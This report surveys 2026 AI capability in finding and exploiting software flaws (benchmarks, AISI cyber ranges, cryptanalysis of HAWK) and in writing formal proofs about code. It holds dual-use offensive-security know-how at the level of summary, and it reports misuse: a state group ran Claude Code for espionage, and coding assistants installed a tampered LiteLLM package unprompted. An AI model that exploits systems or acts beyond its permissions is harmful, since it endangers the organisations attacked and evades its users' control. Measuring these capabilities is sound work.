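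General-purpose models did worse without such specialized systems. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model gets a program's source code and a description of a known vulnerability, and must produce an input that triggers it. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), the benchmark has 1,507 tasks from 188 projects, and the best published score before 2026's models was GPT-5's 22.0%, on a sample of 300 tasks. GPT-5 also searched 431 projects without vulnerability descriptions, and CyberGym reports that it found 22 confirmed vulnerabilities that the maintainers didn't know about, or about one for every 20 projects.

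In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the full CyberGym set. This score isn't strictly comparable with GPT-5's, because Anthropic ran the test itself and GPT-5 had attempted only a sample, but differences in setup are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 serious flaws in Firefox in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). But it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to turn Firefox flaws into working exploits. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. The experiment left out the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to take over a visitor's computer.

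Another Anthropic test covers both finding and exploiting bugs. Each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps and one on the third, but never took full control of a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, roughly twice as many, and took full control of ten programs, or about one for every 700 entry points.

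Two academic benchmarks from the spring of 2026 measure exploitation separately, because they tell the model about the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe both:

- ExploitBench has 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code. The model gets the vulnerable version and the patch, and an automatic check scores 16 stages on the way to full control of V8.
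- ExploitGym has 898 patched flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours, and the standard test switches off some of the software's protections.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 41 fully exploited | 1.7% | – |
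| Claude Mythos Preview | 21 of 41 fully exploited | 17.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |

The last two rows come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% may include credit for partial progress, so it could be closer to Mythos Preview's 21 out of 41 than it appears. Astra's 100% can't include partial credit, because a perfect score requires completing every stage of every exploit.

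The last column is a reason to be cautious about the others. Models may have learned about older flaws, and even how to exploit them, from their training data. OpenAI therefore built a similar test from vulnerabilities at most three months old, and both models did far worse on it. Some of the drop could be because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. But Astra's score was seven times its predecessor's on the new test, compared with 1.3 times on the old one. The old benchmark overstated both models' ability and hid most of the improvement from one to the next.

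Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts (blockchain programs that can hold money) that real attackers had exploited in 2026. This time the models had to find the flaws themselves, and had eight tries at each contract in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and stole a simulated $35 million. The total that Anthropic's best models could steal had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. The amount stolen is a poor measure of skill, because a few contracts hold much more money than others, so one more exploit can add millions of dollars to a model's total.

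### Breaking into a whole network

An attack on a company usually takes many steps across several machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on such attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range in 3 of 10.

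At the time, the model was not clearly cheaper than a person. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500, including failed attempts, while a human expert would charge $1,750 to $2,625 for an assumed 14 hours of work. At AISI's figure of 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model. Bowley's estimate for the model may also have been too high. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI later put the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85, though Mythos Preview could well cost more to run.

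AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the new range had no deliberately planted way in. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no hints about how to do it.

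GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50 and quotes AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

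The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The cost of a success on the same task fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but repeating the measurement with more models could show whether there is one.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

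- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders.
- Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face outwards.

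The setup error let the models past the outermost layer at no cost, so the $168 price covers only the inner layers. The lack of defenders may matter even more, because an alert security team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour intrusion. But many real companies have weaker networks than this one, with old machines that nobody has patched for years.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. It applies this label to a model that can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI says its results support the rating.

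### Measuring progress in hours of human work

Researchers also estimate a trend across many models by asking how long a task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research non-profit, developed this method for software engineering. It works like this:

1. Experts attempt a set of tasks, and researchers record or estimate their times.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
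3. Researchers fit a curve to the model's success rate as the human time increases.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. This is the model's time horizon.
5. They repeat this for successive models and fit an exponential to the horizons.

A typical curve for step 3 is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls on longer tasks. Setting p to 80% gives t = h / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, a model that succeeds half the time on three-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of 45 minutes or less. Two headlines about the same model can therefore differ by a factor of four without contradicting each other.

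If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. A year later, the best model would have a horizon of about 45 minutes if the doubling time were 8 months, or about 94 minutes if it were 4.7 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months |
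| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 5.7 months |
| METR, software engineering | 4.2 months |

The earliest estimate, from Peters (2025) in *Extending cyber task horizons*, used five existing benchmarks and gave the best models a 50% horizon of six minutes. Lyptus tested models with the help of ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models Lyptus tested had a horizon of about three hours. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time covers models since late 2024, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

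The horizons are much less certain, because they depend on how much computing power the model is allowed to use. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours in the Lyptus study. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that this rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers gave the model five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) to retry the tasks it had failed. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, so an attacker who can pay for the extra tokens can be most of a year ahead of the published trend.

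AISI's tasks have also become too easy. The longest takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under AISI's tight token limit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the earlier trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether progress had permanently sped up or jumped once. Nobody can reliably measure a doubling time with tasks that the best models always complete, which is one reason AISI has been building harder ranges.

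### A flaw in the mathematics

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a weakness in the design of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, whereas most of the vulnerabilities above are mistakes in code. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

Mythos Preview found and tested an improved attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. It worked with one researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and who mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore the intended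 security. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no system was at risk.

A verified implementation of HAWK would have had the same weakness, because the mathematical assumption behind the design was too optimistic.

In a second project, the model sped up the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and is still far too slow to use. The model found it in a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to check it. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it. According to Anthropic, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

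### What the models find and what they miss

The evidence is strongest for memory errors in open-source C and C++ programs, partly because most of the tests contain those. CyberGym and much of ExploitGym draw on flaws that fuzzers found through Google's OSS-Fuzz service. A model could score 100% on those flaws and still miss the kinds that fuzzers miss, such as logic bugs.

AI models no longer need a program's source code to analyse it. In a test of working out what a program does from its compiled form alone, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping source code secret therefore gives companies less protection than it used to. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports a similar advantage on internet-connected devices.

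Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides the best evidence about what models still can't do. Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware and use them to achieve a specific result. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings, which presumably reflect what people find hard, don't match how hard the challenges are for the model very well.

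Finding and fixing simpler bugs has become cheap. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests agents on finding and patching security bugs. In November, the leading system scored 80.36% at $3.66 per test. GPT-6 Sol came second with 77.98% at $1.34 per test, less than half the $3.05 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 76.31%.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attackers have used AI, but the documented cases differ from the laboratory results. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on government agencies, banks and chemical manufacturers. According to Tan's summary of the report, the AI did 80–90% of the work, including scanning for weaknesses, stealing passwords and copying out data. Anthropic said that the group had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them, and that Claude's output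 sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work. The group mostly relied on existing hacking tools, and there is little sign that AI gave it new exploits.

In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models. Some companies' AI coding assistants had permission to install software, and they downloaded the tampered version without anyone asking them to. AI helped this attack spread, but it didn't find the flaw. Tan also describes demonstrations on live systems by CodeWall, a security startup. One of its agents broke into the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours and exposed tens of millions of messages. This demonstration is closer to what the laboratory tests measure, although the people running the agent were security professionals.

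AI also seems to have become more useful to people without such skills. RAND ran a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026 and found that access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how well they did on hacking tasks (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). By June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that the agents available in April made hacking abilities accessible to many more people, including those with no special expertise. The trial tested people using AI as an assistant, while an agent can do most of the work itself.

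Attackers may need new flaws less than the laboratory tests suggest. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that much real-world harm comes from flaws that already have a patch, on machines where nobody has installed it. It is hard to tell from a break-in whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, so the public record probably misses some exploits written by models. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reported in December that attacks by AI agents were adding to the demand for specialists who deal with break-ins.

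Limited access to the best models has probably held attackers back too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write exploits. Attackers can avoid these restrictions by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests. By mid-2026, they were about four months behind on individual tasks and seven on The Last Ones, where an attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. If the gap stayed that size, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027. However, AISI warns that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will match the closed models' most recent jumps in capability.

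## How fast has AI improved at writing proofs about code?

In early 2025, AI models could already complete most small proofs in Dafny, where a solver handles much of the proof, but they failed most small proofs in Lean. By mid-2026, the best systems scored over 90% on some standard tests in both languages, and researchers had moved on to testing them on whole projects. The verification language affects both what a model has to write and how hard the task is.

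### Two ways to write a proof

Verification tools come in two main styles. In Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and SPARK (a subset of the language Ada), the programmer adds annotations to the code, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the steps between them. In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, somebody writes out the whole proof for the tool to check.

This Dafny program adds up the first n odd numbers:

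```
method SumOdds(n: nat) returns (total: nat)
  ensures total == n * n
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant k <= n
    invariant total == k * k
  {
    total := total + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which requires the total to equal n². The two `invariant` lines are loop invariants, facts that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. They don't change what the program does, but Dafny rejects it without them, because Dafny reasons about a loop only through its invariants. The solver checks three things:

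1. Before the first pass, k and the total are both 0, and 0 = 0².
2. If the total is k² before a pass, it is k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² afterwards, which matches the new value of k.
3. When the loop stops, k is at most n but no longer less than n. So k = n, and the total is n².

In Dafny, a model must find the invariants, and the solver does the algebra. In Lean, the model must also write out the argument. It would choose induction on k, prove the zero case, then pick the commands, called tactics, that do the algebra for the next case. The difference is one of degree, because some tactics automate routine steps.

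Although solvers help, they are large programs that become part of the trusted base, and their proofs can be fragile. According to a presentation on Lean's website, Leonardo de Moura built a widely used solver before he started Lean, and found that small edits to a program could break its solver-based proofs.

Solvers make verification much easier for AI. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models thousands of specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. The better-known figures of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. Bursuc and colleagues suspect the Lean score was low partly because the models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics.

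### Small problems are nearly used up

| Benchmark | What the model has to write | First score | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Missing annotations in 782 Dafny programs | 68% | 92.7% |
| Verina, proof part | Proofs about 189 short Lean programs | 4.9% | 100% |
| CLEVER | Specification, program and proofs for 161 Lean problems | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| Vericoding, 423 Lean tasks | Program and proof | 22.5% | 95.0% |
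| VeruSAGE-Bench | 849 proofs from Rust system software | 20% | 81% |
| VeriSoftBench, 100-task subset | Proofs from Lean verification projects | 69% | 94% |
| Vero | Programs and all proofs for 43 Lean projects | 27 of 43 | – |

DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore invariants and similar hints that have been deleted from verified programs. Claude 3 Opus set the first score in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 89% by September 2025. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro when Dafny's error messages are sent back to the model for up to 20 attempts. The same model scored 68.5% on a single attempt, so repeated repair explains a lot of the result. Tan classes DafnyBench as a test of local repair because the program and specification are already provided.

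The Verina benchmark tests code, specifications and proofs separately. In the first results, from *VERINA* (Ye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems but a correct proof for only 4.9%, with one attempt at each. By December 2025, Harmonic's prover had settled 96.8% of the proof tasks, according to the company's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, by proving 160 statements and showing that another 23 were false. In one of the false ones, the specification for a program that picks the most frequent numbers in a list mishandled ties. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page now lists a score of 100%, which presumably counts disproofs too.

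Those scores are for proofs about programs that somebody else wrote. When *P³* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write both the program and the proof for Verina's problems, the model solved 68.8%. Having it plan the two together raised this to 74.6%. So Verina can still measure progress in verified programming, even though its proof part no longer can.

CLEVER, the most demanding of these benchmarks, requires a model to write a specification from an English description, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove it correct. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that current agents solve up to 59 of the 161 problems under the original rules. It also found that 80 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. On problems with sound premises, the agents' success rate reached 96.2%, so the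 score of 59 mostly reflects flaws in the benchmark.

### How much of the gain comes from the model?

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reran 423 of the Lean vericoding tasks with newer models. The results help distinguish gains due to better models from gains due to how the models are run. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of these tasks in 2025. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% with five attempts per task, no reasoning before answering and no tools. When it could reason, search Lean's mathematical library and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with fifty.

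So almost all the measured gain came from letting the model think, look things up and keep trying. We can't tell how well GPT-5 would have done with the same help, and the 2025 paper doesn't record GPT-5's reasoning settings. But anyone proving real software correct would provide this help, so 95% is the more useful figure. The ten-call run cost only about $65 for all 423 tasks, or 26 cents per solved task, at list prices and assuming ideal caching.

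Some small programs are still hard for AI to write and verify. Breen and colleagues turned 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny tasks, and their system solved 75% of the easy ones, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. They ran the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems against the original contest tests. Only 38 passed, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from converting Dafny to Python, but the specifications also had no speed requirements, so an agent could choose a slow program that was easy to prove correct.

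### Proofs that depend on a whole project

Small problems are also a poor guide to proving system software. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust projects, including operating systems, a memory allocator and a storage system. The average task has 947 lines, including 50 lines of proof, only one of which concerns a loop invariant. In an older set of small Verus problems, the average was 32 lines, including ten lines of proof, eight of which were loop invariants. An operating system's proof consists mostly of lemmas about large definitions, with few loops like the one above.

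Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81% of these tasks, at an average of 7.2 minutes each. AutoVerus, a specialised system designed for small problems, had solved 20%. Sonnet did best with an ordinary coding agent and a short prompt that was mainly about not cheating. Yang and colleagues also built an elaborate system that taught models proof strategies, but it helped only weaker models and made Sonnet do worse.

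Sonnet then completed 33 of 35 proofs that human experts hadn't finished for an operating system called Atmosphere. In one file, it also identified five specifications that needed changing, and the experts agreed with all five. That file took 12 minutes and cost $11.

The experts' earlier work mattered a great deal, though. Seventeen of the unfinished functions had a partial human proof. Sonnet completed 16 of them when it could see the partial proof, but only six without it. Each of the 849 benchmark tasks includes similar help, because it states the lemmas that the human proof used and so shows how a person broke the problem down.

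*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to know which lemmas matter. On 500 proofs from 23 Lean projects, Gemini 3 Pro solved 41.0% when given only the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 34.8% when given as much of the project as would fit. Aristotle solved 69% of an easier subset of 100 tasks. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph solved 94% of the same subset, not of all 500.

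The hardest of these tests, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026), gives an agent the outline of a Lean project, with the functions it must write and the specifications they must meet. The agent has 90 minutes to write all the code and prove that it meets every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting finished 27 of the 43 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight, and two other configurations finished two each.

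GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications and finished most projects, because its failures were concentrated in a few of them. Projects have 63 specifications on average, so if the failures had been spread at random, the chance of finishing a typical project would have been about 0.02%. In the projects where failures were concentrated, many specifications depended on the same few invariants, which the agent never found. More attempts at each proof wouldn't have helped much. Across all the agents, specifications that needed no helper lemmas passed 84% of the time, compared with 51% for those at the end of a chain of four or more lemmas.

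None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or any later model, so 27 of 43 is probably out of date. The tests also have two gaps that matter for deployed software. Vero has almost no concurrent programs, which do several things at once, and none of the benchmarks tests whether an agent can repair a proof after the code changes.

### An expert as project manager

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how, in 2025, a Galois researcher used Claude Code and Lean to formalise an old paper about concurrent programs. The researcher wrote almost no Lean. The agent drew up a plan, and the researcher told it which stage to do next and stepped in when it got stuck. The result was 2,535 lines of Lean, about half of them proof, covering about half the plan.

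The researcher was surprised that this worked at all, but thought it had taken longer than doing the job by hand. The agent often got stuck repeating the same failed fix. The serious mistakes were rare conceptual ones that Lean accepted. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into comments and based later work on them. An expert had to notice and undo the damage.

### Where the 350-fold figure comes from

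Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, from February 2026, needed much less supervision. AI agents translated all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original. A tool generated the equivalence theorems from the Rocq source, so nobody had to write 1,276 specifications.

The agents finished 97% of the statements alone. The rest were six very hard ones and 33 that depended on them. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the other 33. The team did help with structure by giving the agents finished translations of everything a statement depended on, because a model never succeeded when it had to handle more than nine dependencies at once.

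Theorem Labs describes this as a speed-up of more than 350 times. It compares the 15 hours with an estimated 2.5 person-years, or about 5,200 working hours, for writing the proofs by hand. Nobody did the work by hand. The estimate comes from past projects such as seL4 and CompCert, where the median was 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year.

The write-up applies that rate to the project's 215,000 lines of proof, but this would give 84 person-years, not 2.5. Applying it to the textbook's 6,000 lines of Rocq gives roughly 2.5, and makes more sense because the rate counts lines of code verified. Even so, a rate from kernels and compilers may not suit textbook exercises, and the 15 hours exclude the time spent building the tool. I put much more weight on the 97%, which Theorem Labs measured directly.

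### Microsoft's algorithms and SymCrypt

Microsoft researchers used language models and F*, a solver-based language, to verify about 50 algorithms and data structures from a standard textbook. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that this produced over 100,000 lines of proof within weeks. That is half the length of the original seL4 proof, which took about 20 person-years. The comparison overstates AI's achievement, though, because the algorithms are separate and very well known, and AI proofs tend to be long. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, the median successful proof by Sonnet was 24 lines, while the human experts had needed nine.

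SymCrypt, the Microsoft cryptographic library that Windows and Azure depend on, is better evidence about software that people use. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes complete proofs for the library's new Rust versions of SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. Test builds of Windows already use this code.

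The work is divided like this:

1. Engineers write ordinary Rust, optimised for speed, without changing it to suit the proof.
2. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean.
3. Agents help turn the public standard into a Lean specification, which people review line by line and run against official test data.
4. Agents write most of the proof that the translated code matches the specification, and Lean checks it.

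When an engineer changes the code, the team regenerates the Lean version and reruns the proofs. If a proof breaks, either it needs updating or the change introduced a bug. Agents help update the proofs. The benchmarks leave out this maintenance work. Some of the trusted base is still handwritten, such as short descriptions of what certain processor instructions do.

The Lean presentation quotes Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Microsoft gives no hours or costs to back this up. Cryptographic code is also unusually well suited to verification because its functions are small and public standards already define what they should do.

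### What still needs an expert

In the Galois trial, an expert chose each next step and checked the result. About a year later, agents in Vero completed small projects in 90 minutes without human direction. They chose their own lemmas, and in nearly every finished project they reused lemmas across several specifications. Agents also no longer need an expert to read error messages for them or to fix a proof after a routine change.

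Experts still matter when a proof needs an idea that isn't already in the project. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the routine cases and repairs, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies, and one part about function calls took two days. Sonnet had similar trouble with system software. It solved only 37% of the tasks from a cloud computing controller, where the human proofs often relied on an invariant stronger than the property being proved.

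Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's later proofs about deployed libraries are far larger than anything in these benchmarks, so the benchmarks may already understate what agents can do when they have more than 90 minutes.

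## What have the large AI-written proofs of 2026 established?

In the autumn of 2026, three teams published AI-written proofs that go well beyond the benchmarks in size or in how much of a running program they cover. Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind lf-lean, worked on widely used open-source libraries. Google DeepMind worked on the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 worked on a single program for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers.

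| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 239 fuzz targets from 123 libraries | A test program built on Signal's library | One program |
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit ARM | 64-bit x86 |
| Proof checker | Rocq | Lean | Lean |
| Lines of proof | About 180 million | About 6.5 million | – |
| Time | A few weeks | Four weeks | About six weeks |

### Why prove things about machine code?

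All three teams proved properties of compiled programs, the machine instructions that a processor runs. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler is correct, and often that the supporting code is too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime that lean-zip's proofs did not cover for this reason.

A statically linked program contains all its supporting code in one file, so a proof about that file must also cover the supporting code. If an input could trigger a flaw like the one in Lean's runtime, it would be impossible to prove that the program is memory-safe.

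*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives two further reasons for working at this level. A description of the processor can be smaller than a complete description of a programming language, which leaves less to trust. The same method also works for programs in many languages, including programs written directly in machine instructions.

The disadvantage is that machine code has addresses but no buffers. In the message-copying routine, the line `buf[i] = msg[i]` compiles to several instructions, one of which writes a byte to an address held in a register, a storage slot inside the processor. If the buffer starts at address b, the proof has to show that the instruction writes to b + i, that i is between 0 and 19, and that the write leaves the rest of memory unchanged, including the stored address where the program will continue when the routine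 ends. Tools for source code usually handle most of this automatically.

### From a fuzz target to a theorem

A fuzz target has an unwritten rule that no input should crash it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic expressed such rules as properties of the compiled programs. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

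In simplified form, each theorem looks like this:

∀x: |x| < 64 MB ⟹ ∃n: stepⁿ(start(x)) is a normal exit

Here start(x) is the state of the machine when the program begins with input x, and step runs one instruction. The theorem is that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program reaches a normal exit after some number of steps. The full property also rules out memory-safety errors and failed assertions during the run, because a program can still exit normally after a stray write.

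The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them.

By Chlipala's shortcut, proving that a program doesn't crash also rules out code injection, since injected code could crash the program. So, if the trusted base is sound, no input under 64 megabytes lets anyone take over any of the 239 programs.

The theorem doesn't require the library to decode images correctly, though. One that decoded every photograph as a grey rectangle could satisfy the theorem if it never crashed or misused memory.

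Proving a library's fuzz targets safe also falls well short of proving the library safe, because the proof covers only the code those targets call. There were 239 targets for 123 libraries, or about two per library. GStreamer's two active fuzz targets reached about 19% of its code. An application may call functions that no target calls, or call the same function with different settings.

The new proofs cover 239 entry points. Anthropic's earlier test of exploit finding used about 7,000, from roughly a thousand open-source projects, so the proofs cover about 3% as many. This is a very large advance on what anyone had proved before, but most well-tested open-source code still has no proof, and the 7,000 entry points don't include most other software.

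The 64-megabyte limit excludes some real bugs. For example, the theorem would not cover the libxml2 flaw that appears only with inputs larger than 2 gigabytes, although an application can close this gap by refusing large files. The proofs also assume a computer that runs a single thread, or sequence of instructions, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. They therefore don't address bugs in which two threads change the same data in an order that causes a failure.

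### Why did 391 lines of C need 630,000 lines of proof?

One of the programs has 391 lines of C, and its proof has about 630,000 lines. That is roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 23 for the seL4 microkernel.

Most of the difference probably comes from code that the programmer didn't write. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, 630,000 lines would correspond to about 19,000 instructions.

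The 391 lines of C probably compiled to far fewer than 19,000 instructions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the 6,657 lines of C and assembly in xv6, a small teaching operating system, compile to 8,725 instructions, or about 1.3 per line. At that rate, 391 lines would give about 500 instructions. Even if the true number were several times higher, most of the binary would be supporting code, such as the standard C library functions that allocate memory and handle input. A proof about the whole binary has to cover whatever supporting code runs.

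The rest of the length comes from detail. For each instruction, the proof has to show which register or memory location changed, what stayed the same and which instruction comes next. It then has to combine thousands of these facts into statements about loops and functions. An AI agent has less reason than a person to keep such a proof short, because the proof checker will check all of it anyway.

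The total of 180 million lines is therefore a poor measure of how much software Anthropic proved safe. Many of the binaries contain the same standard library, so the proofs probably repeat much of the same reasoning. The proofs are also about four and a half times as long as the Linux kernel, which makes them impractical for people to read. That matters little if Rocq accepts them, although long proofs still take computing time to check and can be harder to repair after a change.

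### Bugs, patches and the targets left unproved

Nobody can finish the proof when a bug makes a program violate its specification, as with the copy routine that lacked a length check. A model that identifies why the proof failed can often work backwards from the instruction where it failed to an input that triggers the bug. It can then patch the program and prove the new version.

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs this way that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. They included logic errors and buffer overflows, one of them in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Google's service had been fuzzing these libraries, so they had already been seriously searched for bugs. Not all of the bugs would be useful to an attacker, because a crash may only stop a program.

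If Claude fixed a bug in a library and then proved the library safe, the proof applies to the patched version, and the library's users don't benefit until its maintainers accept and release the patch. This can take a long time. Five months into Project Glasswing, only about 9% of the reported vulnerabilities had a confirmed fix.

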